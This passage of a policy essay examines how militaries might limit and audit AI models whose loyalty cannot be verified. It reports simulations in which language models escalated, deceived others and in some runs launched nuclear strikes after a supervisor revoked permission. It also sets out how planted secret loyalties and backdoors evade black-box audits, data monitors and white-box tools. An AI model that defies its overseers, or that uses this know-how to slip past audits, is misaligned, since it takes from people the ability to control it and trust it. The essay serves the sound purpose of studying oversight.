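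The arrangement could still serve audiences that distrust one another. A ministry, a legislature and an ally could each run one of the servers, and each would need to trust only its own. But the legislature and the ally do not answer to the ministry, so by running servers they would be doing part of the verification from outside.

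## The case for withholding authority from AI that nobody can verify

An army that cannot tell whether a model is loyal can still limit what it does. It can keep the model away from weapons, require an officer to approve each strike, or use it only to order spare parts. People who favour such limits accept much of the case against the alternatives. Auditors may miss a backdoor, owners may not look for one, and a lock does not show whom a model serves. They argue that until somebody solves these problems, people should keep the decisions where a machine's mistake would do the most harm.

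### Limiting the damage

A bank manager who can't be sure a new cashier is honest limits the cash in his drawer. The same reasoning applies to a military model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is disloyal and *H* the most harm it could do with the authority it has. The expected harm from disloyalty is at most *pH*. Inspectors and designers try to reduce *p*, but nobody can yet say how far they have succeeded. Commanders can reduce *H* by withholding authority, even if they don't know *p*.

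Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support this view on technical grounds, pointing out that AI has no counterpart to the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors use. They want researchers and diplomats to work out agreements that limit the most dangerous military uses. The American advocacy group ARI adds in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave in conditions unlike their training. But ARI also sees a serious case for autonomy in war, where machines can process information faster than any human team.

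Human Rights Watch has worked on the issue for more than a decade (*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). In April, it and a Harvard Law School clinic told an Irish parliamentary committee that states should adopt a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons (*Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that specifically target people, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026). Anthropic drew the line at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

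The inability to verify the machines is only part of the reason for these limits. Hehir expects the risks to remain even if the weapons become more capable, because a weapon that could tell friend from foe could also hunt particular people. A clean audit would also not persuade someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Limited authority is a substitute for verification only when the limits exist because nobody can verify the machine, and those limits could loosen as audits improve.

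### Language models in simulated crises

Fujimoto and Benz support their case with experiments in which language models make decisions in imaginary conflicts. The best known appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. They created eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, and had a copy of the same model run each one. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation's model wrote down its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. In the prompts, the researchers told the models that the actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

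Rivera and colleagues tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the peaceful start. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Some of the models' stated reasons were deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

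These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023. One was a base version of GPT-4, without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately. They also caution that their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour. Every nation in a simulation ran on the same model, so an arms race shows how copies of one model treat one another, not how a model would treat a human government.

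Xu, Li and colleagues came closer to testing control in *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), because their agents had a supervisor. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3, in three stages designed to bring an agent's aims of being helpful, harmless and honest into conflict. Some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and better reasoning did not prevent this. In some runs, an agent launched a nuclear strike after its supervisor had revoked its autonomy and refused its request for permission.

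Xu and colleagues built the test to expose disobedience, so it shows that disobedience can happen but not how often it would happen in service. The test is more useful for deciding what kind of limit to set. The supervisor withdrew permission in words, but the agent could still choose the launch action. A model with no connection to a launcher cannot launch anything, even if it ignores a refusal. An instruction works only if the model obeys it, so engineers have to build any limit on an untrusted model into the equipment around it.

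Researchers have repeated the exercise with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends the testing of frontier models from escalation to decisions about proliferation and arms control. The studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say whether newer models are becoming safer.

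None of the three crisis simulations planted a secret loyalty, so they are evidence only about judgement and obedience. Because they are also black-box tests, a calm performance would not show that a model is safe to put in charge, for the same reasons that ordinary acceptance tests are weak evidence of loyalty. A reckless performance is more informative, because one unauthorised launch proves that the model is capable of launching without authorisation.

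### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe a machine's authority by a person's place in "the loop", the process that leads to a decision. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. An air-defence gun could work in any of these ways, and they differ most when the operator does nothing, because the gun then fires if he is on the loop but not if he is in it.

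A disloyal or faulty weapon is therefore more dangerous when the person only monitors it, because he has to notice the problem and act in time. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. Yet American officials have been moving towards monitoring for some years. In 2020 the general in charge of defending North America told senators that the forces needed to get away from "human in the loop" to keep up with events. Four years later, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

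DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, quotes both men in *The End of the Loop* and argues that the Pentagon should drop the term. DiNapoli gives the example of a car whose cruise control keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but on it if the loop means only the control of speed. The same ambiguity arises with a fighter pilot who gives orders to a group of uncrewed aircraft. The term also sets no standard for how much the person must understand or do, and it draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system earlier. DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control", established by various means from development to use.

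### When approval becomes a formality

In the spring of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, points out that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used before those decisions. An officer who approves every target meets the legal requirement for a responsible person, but whether he would stop a bad strike depends on what he knows and how long he has.

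On 16 September, five witnesses from research and human rights organisations appeared before a human rights commission in the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among the growing concerns. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. One witness, Joe Chapa, published an article in 2024 asking people to stop saying "human in the loop".

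Whether speed makes approval meaningless depends partly on staffing. Twenty officers who each spent twelve hours a day reviewing targets would have under three minutes per target if they had to review 5,000 a day, the capacity GZERO Media gives for Maven with language models. At the actual pace in Iran, 13,000 targets in 38 days, they would have about 42 minutes per target. That is long enough to look at fresh imagery and telephone somebody, unless the targets arrive in bursts or the officers have other duties. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent.

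Even with enough time, people may trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event about 40 per cent of the time, while students without the aid rarely did. Those with the aid also followed most of its wrong instructions, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

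Trained officers may do better than students, but training can also make the problem worse. After Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the Defense Science Board found that their crews had learned to trust the system's software. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulation, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. So armies can probably reduce automation bias by teaching officers how these systems fail, but it is much harder to teach them to recognise a planted falsehood that looks like every other item on the screen.

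An officer can best check a machine when he knows something that did not come from it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A reviewer who sees only a model's summary of its own evidence has no comparable knowledge to check it against.

### Checking the limit itself

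When a military says its AI makes no lethal decisions, somebody has to check that claim. Checking it is easier than auditing a model for hidden loyalty. An inspector can trace the connections between the model and a weapon, try to send a firing command without approval, and compare the approval records with the strikes. None of this requires the model's weights, so the military loses one of its better reasons for refusing an outside inspector.

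But many limits are software settings or policies, which the people they restrain can change. A drone that waits for approval today might need only an update to attack without it. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Outsiders may also be unable to establish afterwards what happened. According to Hehir, when the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether anyone had used AI. If that is right, the department itself could not have shown that it kept to a limit.

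A commander can confirm the limit on an AI's authority for himself by inspecting the equipment. But a legislature that distrusts him cannot take his word for it, just as it could not take his word that the model was loyal. An outsider still has to verify the limit, though that is simpler than verifying the model's loyalty.

### Rivals who keep their machines fast

In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued against fixed limits before senators. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports his example of a space-based interceptor that would try to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. If an officer spent a minute studying the warning, the interceptor would have 30 seconds left. Michael said the rules should change more often, to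 suit the threat and the technology. He also accused China of copying American models and removing their guardrails. An army whose weapons wait for approval may lose to a rival whose weapons don't.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, interviewed for Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, said the United States was ignoring its ability to set international norms. She pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which other states concluded despite objections from some major military powers. That precedent has weakened. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several European states bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared an attack.

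An army can also benefit from limiting AI authority without a treaty. A weapon that secretly serves a foreign government or a contractor endangers its owner whatever the rival does, so the army has a selfish reason not to give an unverified machine wide authority. Michael's interceptor is a special case because it attacks a missile where few civilians could be nearby. Commanders can decide beforehand when to switch it on and what it may hit, and the Red Cross's proposed ban would not cover it. The example therefore justifies autonomy against incoming missiles much better than autonomy against people.

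### Advice without authority

Rivera and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were more likely to advise decision-makers than to act alone, and that human oversight made the advisory role safer. But they warned that people might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officials have paid little attention to systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action, because they assume that systems that only advise leave human judgement intact. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such systems, and commanders find the systems' recommendations hard to check independently when time is short.

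If a commander takes the first option on a list nine times in ten, whoever controls the order of the list controls most of his decisions. A disloyal model could rank a reasonable option that suits its hidden principal above a slightly better one, and the commander would approve it in good conscience.

DiNapoli's version of human control partly accounts for this, because it applies to earlier stages as well as the final decision. An army could require a second analyst to confirm each target using imagery the model had not selected. It could also give some staff the raw reports and compare their conclusions with the model's. These measures can work, but they sacrifice much of the speed that made the model attractive. They are also a form of verification, one that checks each of the model's outputs instead of checking the model in advance.

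### Where a limit would be enough

For nuclear launch, withholding authority from AI could remove nearly all of the need to verify it. Launch decisions are rare, and engineers can leave AI out of the launch equipment. DiNapoli quotes a 2024 White House framework that forbade agencies to use AI meant to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* describes a bipartisan bill to deny federal money for AI that launches nuclear weapons or selects their targets without meaningful human control. If no model can reach the launch system, nobody needs to know whether a model would launch loyally. A rival state would still want proof that AI had been kept out of the system. The limit would also not stop a model that interprets early-warning data from giving a false warning,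 which could lead a president to order a launch.

Logistics is also a promising use for AI that nobody can verify. A model that orders fuel and spare parts makes many small decisions. Staff can reverse most of them and can count the stock in the warehouse without relying on the model. If the software around the model caps the size of each order and gives it no access to ammunition, an ordinary stock audit may be enough. The main exception is a slow diversion of supplies to units that a plotter controls. Each order could stay under the cap, so auditors would have to add up months of orders to detect the diversion.

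Human approval is harder to rely on for targeting. It could make outside verification of the model unnecessary if reviewers had time to confirm each target from separate evidence and did so, but an army that adopts AI to strike thousands of targets will be tempted to skip this check. A rule that a human must approve each attack also protects poorly against a coup. A plotter needs many people to obey when each soldier fires his own weapon, but would need only one loyal operator to approve the attacks of a thousand drones and still satisfy the rule.

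There is almost no authority to withhold from an AI that analyzes intelligence. A model that writes the daily brief cannot fire weapons, buy anything or give orders, so a strict limit on its authority would change nothing. Its influence comes from readers believing what it writes, and they can reduce that influence only by reading more of the underlying reports themselves or by giving the work back to people. An army that wants to rely on such a model needs evidence about the model itself, and a legislature that fears the army's leaders would need that evidence from someone other than the army.

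## Can an auditor find a hidden loyalty?

An outside auditor's independence provides no assurance if the auditor cannot detect what is wrong with a model. Researchers test auditors by giving them models with a hidden behaviour that the researchers already know about, then checking the auditors' findings against it. The results depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and what they already suspect.

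### Asking a model whom it serves

Lamerton and Roger's test, published in May 2026, is the most direct because their models were loyal to a person. The models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They behaved like ordinary assistants unless a user with extreme views wanted to do something that would help one particular politician. They then encouraged the user, even if the plan involved violence or sabotage. In new conversations of this kind, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time, so an auditor who happened to start one would probably have noticed.

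The researchers ran audits at five levels of knowledge. At level one, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level two, the auditor also knew that some models have secret loyalties. At level three, the auditor also knew the condition that triggered the loyalty, but not which politician it served. At level four, the auditor knew the politician's name but not the condition, and at level five, the auditor knew both.

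At each level the researchers tried five black-box methods. They asked the model directly whom it served. They wrote the opening words of a confession for it to finish, either as a public answer or as private notes. They removed the chat format, so that the model continued a piece of text, and they let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 responses per model, from ten prompts used three times each.

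At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 responses from the three models revealed the loyalty. Even an auditor who knew exactly what triggered the loyalty did not find it without the politician's name. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and grades them, did no better, giving the loyal models about the same grades as the original models, which had not been made loyal.

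Once the auditors knew the name, some responses revealed the loyalty. Direct questioning of the middle-sized model worked best, revealing it in five of 30 responses (17 per cent). The two methods that supplied the start of a confession still found nothing in any of the three models. Across all five methods and three models, 21 of 450 responses revealed the loyalty, just under 5 per cent.

### What a 17 per cent hit rate means

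These rates are per response, not per audit, so they understate how often an auditor who collects many responses would see at least one hit. If responses were independent and only 3 per cent of them revealed the loyalty, an auditor who collected 30 would have a 60 per cent chance of at least one hit. Finding no hits in 30 responses is weak evidence that there is no hidden loyalty, because by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

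Recognising a true confession is harder than getting one, because a model pressed to confess may make up a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's automated judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but a check by hand confirmed only 71. The researchers could check because they knew what the real loyalty was. An army's auditor wouldn't know, and might get confessions of loyalty to several different parties with no way to tell which, if any, is true.

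Watching for loyal behaviour has the same difficulty. At level five, Petri's conversations drew loyal behaviour from the loyal models in 40 to 50 per cent of attempts. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of attempts. A model may encourage an extremist only because it is bad at refusing.

An auditor therefore needs a comparison. When the researchers used the five black-box methods on the middle-sized model at level five, 18 per cent of 50 responses revealed a loyalty to the correct politician. When they put four other politicians' names in the same prompts, the rate was between 4 and 8 per cent. That gap is reasonable evidence of a specific loyalty, but the auditor had to know both the name and the condition to find it.

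Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small. They also found that the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own test conversations, so some audits may have failed because the loyalty was unusually narrow. They did not try white-box methods, which they suggest might succeed where black-box methods failed.

### Reading the training data

Checking the training data worked better, and it did not require the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger tested three sets of training conversations, in which 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent were planted. An AI monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each set and rated how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. In the 12.5 per cent set, it gave seven conversations the top rating, and five of those were planted. Three of the five top-rated conversations were planted in the 6.25 per cent set,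 and one of the three in the 3.125 per cent set.

These fractions measure how often a flag was right, but not how many planted conversations the monitor missed. A hundred conversations from the first set would contain about 12 planted ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40 per cent of the planted conversations. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations from each set, or about 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

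Suppose those two rates held for a million conversations, 100 of them planted. The monitor would flag about 40 of the planted conversations and 20,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 500 would be right. An auditor could still sort the flags by whom they favour, and 40 conversations praising the same obscure general might stand out.

The test was also fairly easy in that the planted conversations encouraged political violence, which any monitor should flag. A loyalty that only biased procurement advice would leave much less obvious traces. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks might evade the check altogether. IAPS recommends that developers also keep auditable records of which data they used and where it came from. An auditor could then start with data of doubtful origin instead of a random sample.

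### Exercises with wider access

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Its hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded, rather than to serve any person. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only query the models could not identify which ones were underperforming on purpose.

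This supports giving auditors more access, but a test with four teams and one model is too small to establish a success rate. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 25 per cent.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so that researchers can repeat the exercise many times. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

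Those rates are per audit, so they are not directly comparable with Lamerton and Roger's 17 per cent. They also overstate how well the auditor would do in practice. With ten guesses, a real auditor would have at least nine false leads to rule out. Every model in the collection has something to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse an honest model.

None of the white-box tools did as well as the best black-box tools, and one that was meant to make models more honest reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent. Models often reported faults they did not have when this tool was used on them, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases, a tool identified the right subject but the agent did not follow it up.

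One of the 14 behaviours resembles a loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a black-box tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar method, letting the model write both sides of a conversation, had revealed nothing about Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditor named the politician. Success in finding one hidden preference therefore doesn't reliably predict success in finding another.

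### Looking inside the model

The most encouraging white-box result of 2026 comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their auditor needs no idea of what the hidden behaviour is or what sets it off, but does need the suspect's internal activity and a public model believed to be clean. The auditor trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never touch the hidden behaviour, so the imitation learns everything except that. For any new prompt *x*, the auditor can then compute a score such as

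*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*<sub>imitation</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>suspect</sub>(*x*)‖,

where *h* is the internal activity at one layer of the network and the sum runs over the layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ordinary prompts on this model. Two groups close to the trigger, one about Harry Potter in general and one about obsession with a fictional series, scored in the top 5 per cent, although neither would set off the behaviour. An auditor with no prior suspicions would therefore have known roughly where to look.

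Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight models with backdoors, and in all eight, prompts that set off the backdoor scored far above ordinary ones. But eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent. The successes also came from prompts that contained the trigger, which a real auditor would not have. That auditor would have to rely on the pool containing a prompt close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few such prompts to theirs.

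The model most relevant to government work produced the weakest of the eight signals. It slanted its advice only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

Haselhorst and colleagues caution that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". All the test models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the method may not work on the much larger models that armed forces buy. The method gave weak signals for two Chinese models that the researchers checked for political censorship. An arbitrary password is also hard to find this way, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

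Their task was also easier than AuditBench's. Their method ranks prompts for a person to investigate, while AuditBench's agent had to describe the behaviour correctly. This may explain much of the difference between the two sets of white-box results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which examines the weights without running the model and can recover part of a trigger phrase. The method recovered nothing from 16 models built to evade it.

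### The model that looked up one man's opinions

Outsiders with no special access have caught one deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, favouring a particular person, Elon Musk. The chat interface displayed the model's searches, so users noticed within days of its release in July 2025 that it looked up Musk's views. When asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for his posts on the subject. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, cites the case as a warning.

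There is no public evidence that anyone planted this behaviour, so it is a poor example of a secret loyalty. But it does show that this kind of behaviour is easy to catch when, as here, the model displays its steps openly and a very large number of people are watching.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers some evidence that visible reasoning matters to auditing. An AI auditor with black-box and white-box tools looked for planted biases in models that made clinical judgements. It detected racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. The success of black-box auditing had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Auditors who use only black-box methods may largely be finding what models write down.

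A military model on a classified network has far fewer users, who may see only its finished answers. An auditor should at least have the model's written reasoning and a log of every search it made. These records would still not expose a loyalty that the model never put into words.

### What a clean audit is worth

The arithmetic of acceptance tests also applies to audits. Suppose again that one model in a hundred is disloyal and that honest models always pass. If an audit cannot catch any disloyal models, a model that passes still has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the audit catches half of them, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, and if it catches 95 per cent, to about 0.05 per cent, or one in two thousand.

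An audit that catches half of all disloyal models only halves the buyer's risk, though it would be a good research result. Without audits, an army with ten separately trained models would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of owning at least one disloyal model. If all ten passed such an audit, the chance would be about 5 per cent. If they passed the best of the three audits instead, it would be about half a per cent.

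The figure that applies depends on the auditor's access and knowledge. For Lamerton and Roger's models, a black-box auditor who lacked the politician's name was close to the first case, so a clean report would have been very weak evidence of a model's loyalty. AuditBench's best tool reached the middle case, but on models that were probably easier to audit than a real attacker's. No published method has been shown to reach the third. To be 95 per cent confident that a method catches at least 95 per cent of hidden loyalties, its users would need to find about 60 planted ones in a row.

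Governments could organise a trial of that size. IAPS recommends government-led exercises in which private security companies try to compromise frontier models. If auditors then examined the models without knowing which ones the companies had altered, they would learn what share of the altered models they catch. That rate would apply only to loyalties like the ones in the exercise, and the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a method that catches every possible backdoor.

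The exercises should include unaltered models too, because false alarms matter a great deal when disloyalty is rare. If one model in 100 is disloyal, and an audit catches 95 per cent of disloyal models but also flags 5 per cent of honest ones, a flagged model is still about five times more likely to be honest than disloyal. A minister who wanted to keep using a flagged model could reasonably cite those odds.

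### Are loyalties easier to catch than other faults?

A more hopeful argument, made in May 2026, is that secret loyalties are easier to catch than aims a model develops by accident. It relies on the short list of principals, the differences between companies' models, and the point that a single discovery can expose the person behind a loyalty.

The list of principals is short. An estimated 25 or so people are high priority, counting leaders of hostile states, senior officials at home and heads of AI companies. Adding every technical employee with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support this approach, because black-box methods began to work only when the auditor had a name.

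But even with a name, Petri could not distinguish the loyal models from the originals at level four, so an auditor has to try each name under many conditions. With 25 names, 40 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would need 20,000 conversations, which a defence ministry could afford. With 2,000 names it would need 1.6 million, and 40 conditions may be far too few. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad list, and they recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

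A longer list also produces more false suspects. Suppose the auditor collects 50 responses for each name, and each response about an innocent person has a 6 per cent chance of looking like a confession, which is about the rate for the four other politicians in Lamerton and Roger's comparison. About one innocent name in 370 would then, by chance, score at least 18 per cent, the real principal's score. A list of 25 names would probably include no such person, while a list of 2,000 would include about five. More tests should clear most of those five, but a leak before then could put innocent people under suspicion.

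The claim that loyalties differ between companies is plausible, and it matters because Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs a clean model for comparison. If the suspect and the comparison model shared a loyalty, the imitation might reproduce the behaviour the auditor was looking for. Two models from the same developer, or two that learned from the same tainted data, would be a bad pair to compare.

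The claim that one discovery exposes the principal is the weakest of the three. If auditors trace a loyalty to an employee, the company can dismiss him and a court may convict him, which should deter others. A foreign intelligence service is harder to punish. Finding whom a model favours also does not establish who made it do so. Grok consulted Musk's views without any sign that he had arranged it, and a general's rival could plant a loyalty to the general for auditors to find, in order to ruin him. Investigators would need the developer's training records to tell whether the person favoured had arranged the loyalty.

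So the hopeful argument may well be right that loyalties are easier to find than accidental misalignment, but a buyer needs them to be easy enough to find, which is a higher standard. The position paper on secret loyalties also calls the threat addressable and sets out a five-part research agenda: build more varied test models, try existing defences on them, study which attacks are feasible, protect the infrastructure that defenders rely on, and learn to detect and remove a loyalty after training. For anyone who has to interpret an audit, trying existing defences is the most urgent part, because the results would show how often to assume an audit catches a loyalty.

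### What access an auditor needs

An outsider who can only query a model should not certify its loyalty. Such black-box tests are still worth running, and in AuditBench they did better than the white-box tools. But a clean result means little when the auditor has no specific loyalty in mind to test for. A serious auditor needs access to the model's weights and internal activity, its training data with records of where the data came from, and a comparison model from an unrelated source. For a military model, the training data includes any classified material that the armed forces used to adapt it after purchase.

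The auditor also needs to know who might want to corrupt the model and when it would matter. In Lamerton and Roger's study, knowing the principal's name made more difference than the choice of questioning method. A counterintelligence officer may know which foreign service has been approaching a contractor's engineers, and a planner knows when a biased brief would do the most harm. Researchers at a university laboratory would need to be told both.

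An insider with the same access could run all of these tests equally well. The score that Haselhorst and colleagues compute does not depend on who computes it, and a competent team inside the defence ministry might do better than an outsider because of what it knows about threats. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that outsiders are better at finding hidden loyalties.

In practice, insiders often have less than full access. The company holds the original training data but may not be cleared to see what the armed forces added, and the armed forces may never have seen the company's data. An outsider with legal powers over both could compile a fuller record than either has. A ministry could do the same if its contracts gave it access to the data, so this argument supports complete access more than independence.

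Independence matters most in deciding which principals to test for. A ministry's own auditors would find it hard to propose 20,000 conversations to test whether the model favours their minister, or the president who appointed him. If they leave those names out, the audit can miss a loyalty to either man although every test was done properly. Someone who does not answer to such people should therefore help choose the names, even if insiders run the tests.

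## How well have owners checked their own systems?

We can judge whether owners use their access well by their past conduct. Armed forces have tested their own weapons for generations, and AI companies monitor their own models. Most of the known faults were errors, not disloyalty, but someone still had to notice them, report them and act on them. Owners have often done one of these things without the others.

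### Why Congress wanted a separate tester

In the mid-1960s the US Army sent soldiers to Vietnam with a new rifle, the M16, which jammed in combat. The Army was responsible for checking the rifle, and it had changed the powder in the cartridges. When the manufacturer found that many rifles could not pass their acceptance tests with the new powder, the Army let it keep testing with the old one. The rifles therefore passed tests that left out the ammunition soldiers would use. Soldiers wrote home about the jams, some of the letters reached Congress, and in 1967 a House subcommittee concluded that the Army's conduct bordered on criminal negligence.

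The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, was failing tests by the early 1980s. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, members of Congress name the rifle and the gun among the scandals that led Congress to create the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The Senate approved the idea 91 to 5. Congress made the office independent by statute and had it report directly to both the defence secretary and Congress.

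The first director started in 1985. That August, after realistic tests that the new office had monitored, the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Congress had to create the office, but although it was inside the Pentagon, it was independent enough of the Army to help stop a bad weapon.

An outsider also spotted the Patriot battery's timing error before the deadly Scud strike of 1991. On 11 February Israel, which had its own Patriots, sent the American programme office data showing that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours. The Americans had assumed that crews would not run a battery for that long. They wrote a correction within days, but it reached the battery in Saudi Arabia on 26 February, the day after the strike. Israel found the fault by using the equipment differently, without inspection or special access.

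### What the test office found, and what it lost

The office kept finding faults that the services had missed or accepted. In its annual report for 2019, for example, it judged the gun on the Air Force's F-35 unacceptably inaccurate, three years after the Air Force had declared the aircraft ready for combat. The report was unclassified, so legislators and journalists could read it too.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he cut the office from 126 authorised civilian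 posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. By that September it had recovered to 45 positions. Hegseth later defended his wider reforms as accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in fighting.

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to assess the damage. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the testing office's remaining staff said they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract stopped. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

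The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Defense News notes that some programmes left oversight for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation, but that the number had been steady for years before the drop. The office oversaw only 15 of the about 110 programmes using a faster route for buying weapons, and its staff feared the services might use that route to avoid realistic testing.

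The auditors found a greater risk that a faulty weapon would get through testing, but no confirmed case. A smaller office also finds fewer faults, so the lack of a case is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. The department had not filed a report that Congress required on the effects of the cuts by May 2026. According to Senator Warren's office, by the end of July the department had also removed the unclassified annual reports from the test office's website. The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, but anyone could check whether the reports were on the website.

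None of this work addresses loyalty directly. The test office judges whether a weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, and a drone that secretly obeyed a contractor could meet all four criteria. The office's history is still evidence that a partly independent tester can catch errors its colleagues overlook, and that people embarrassed by its findings can shrink the office.

### Ten projects and three members of staff

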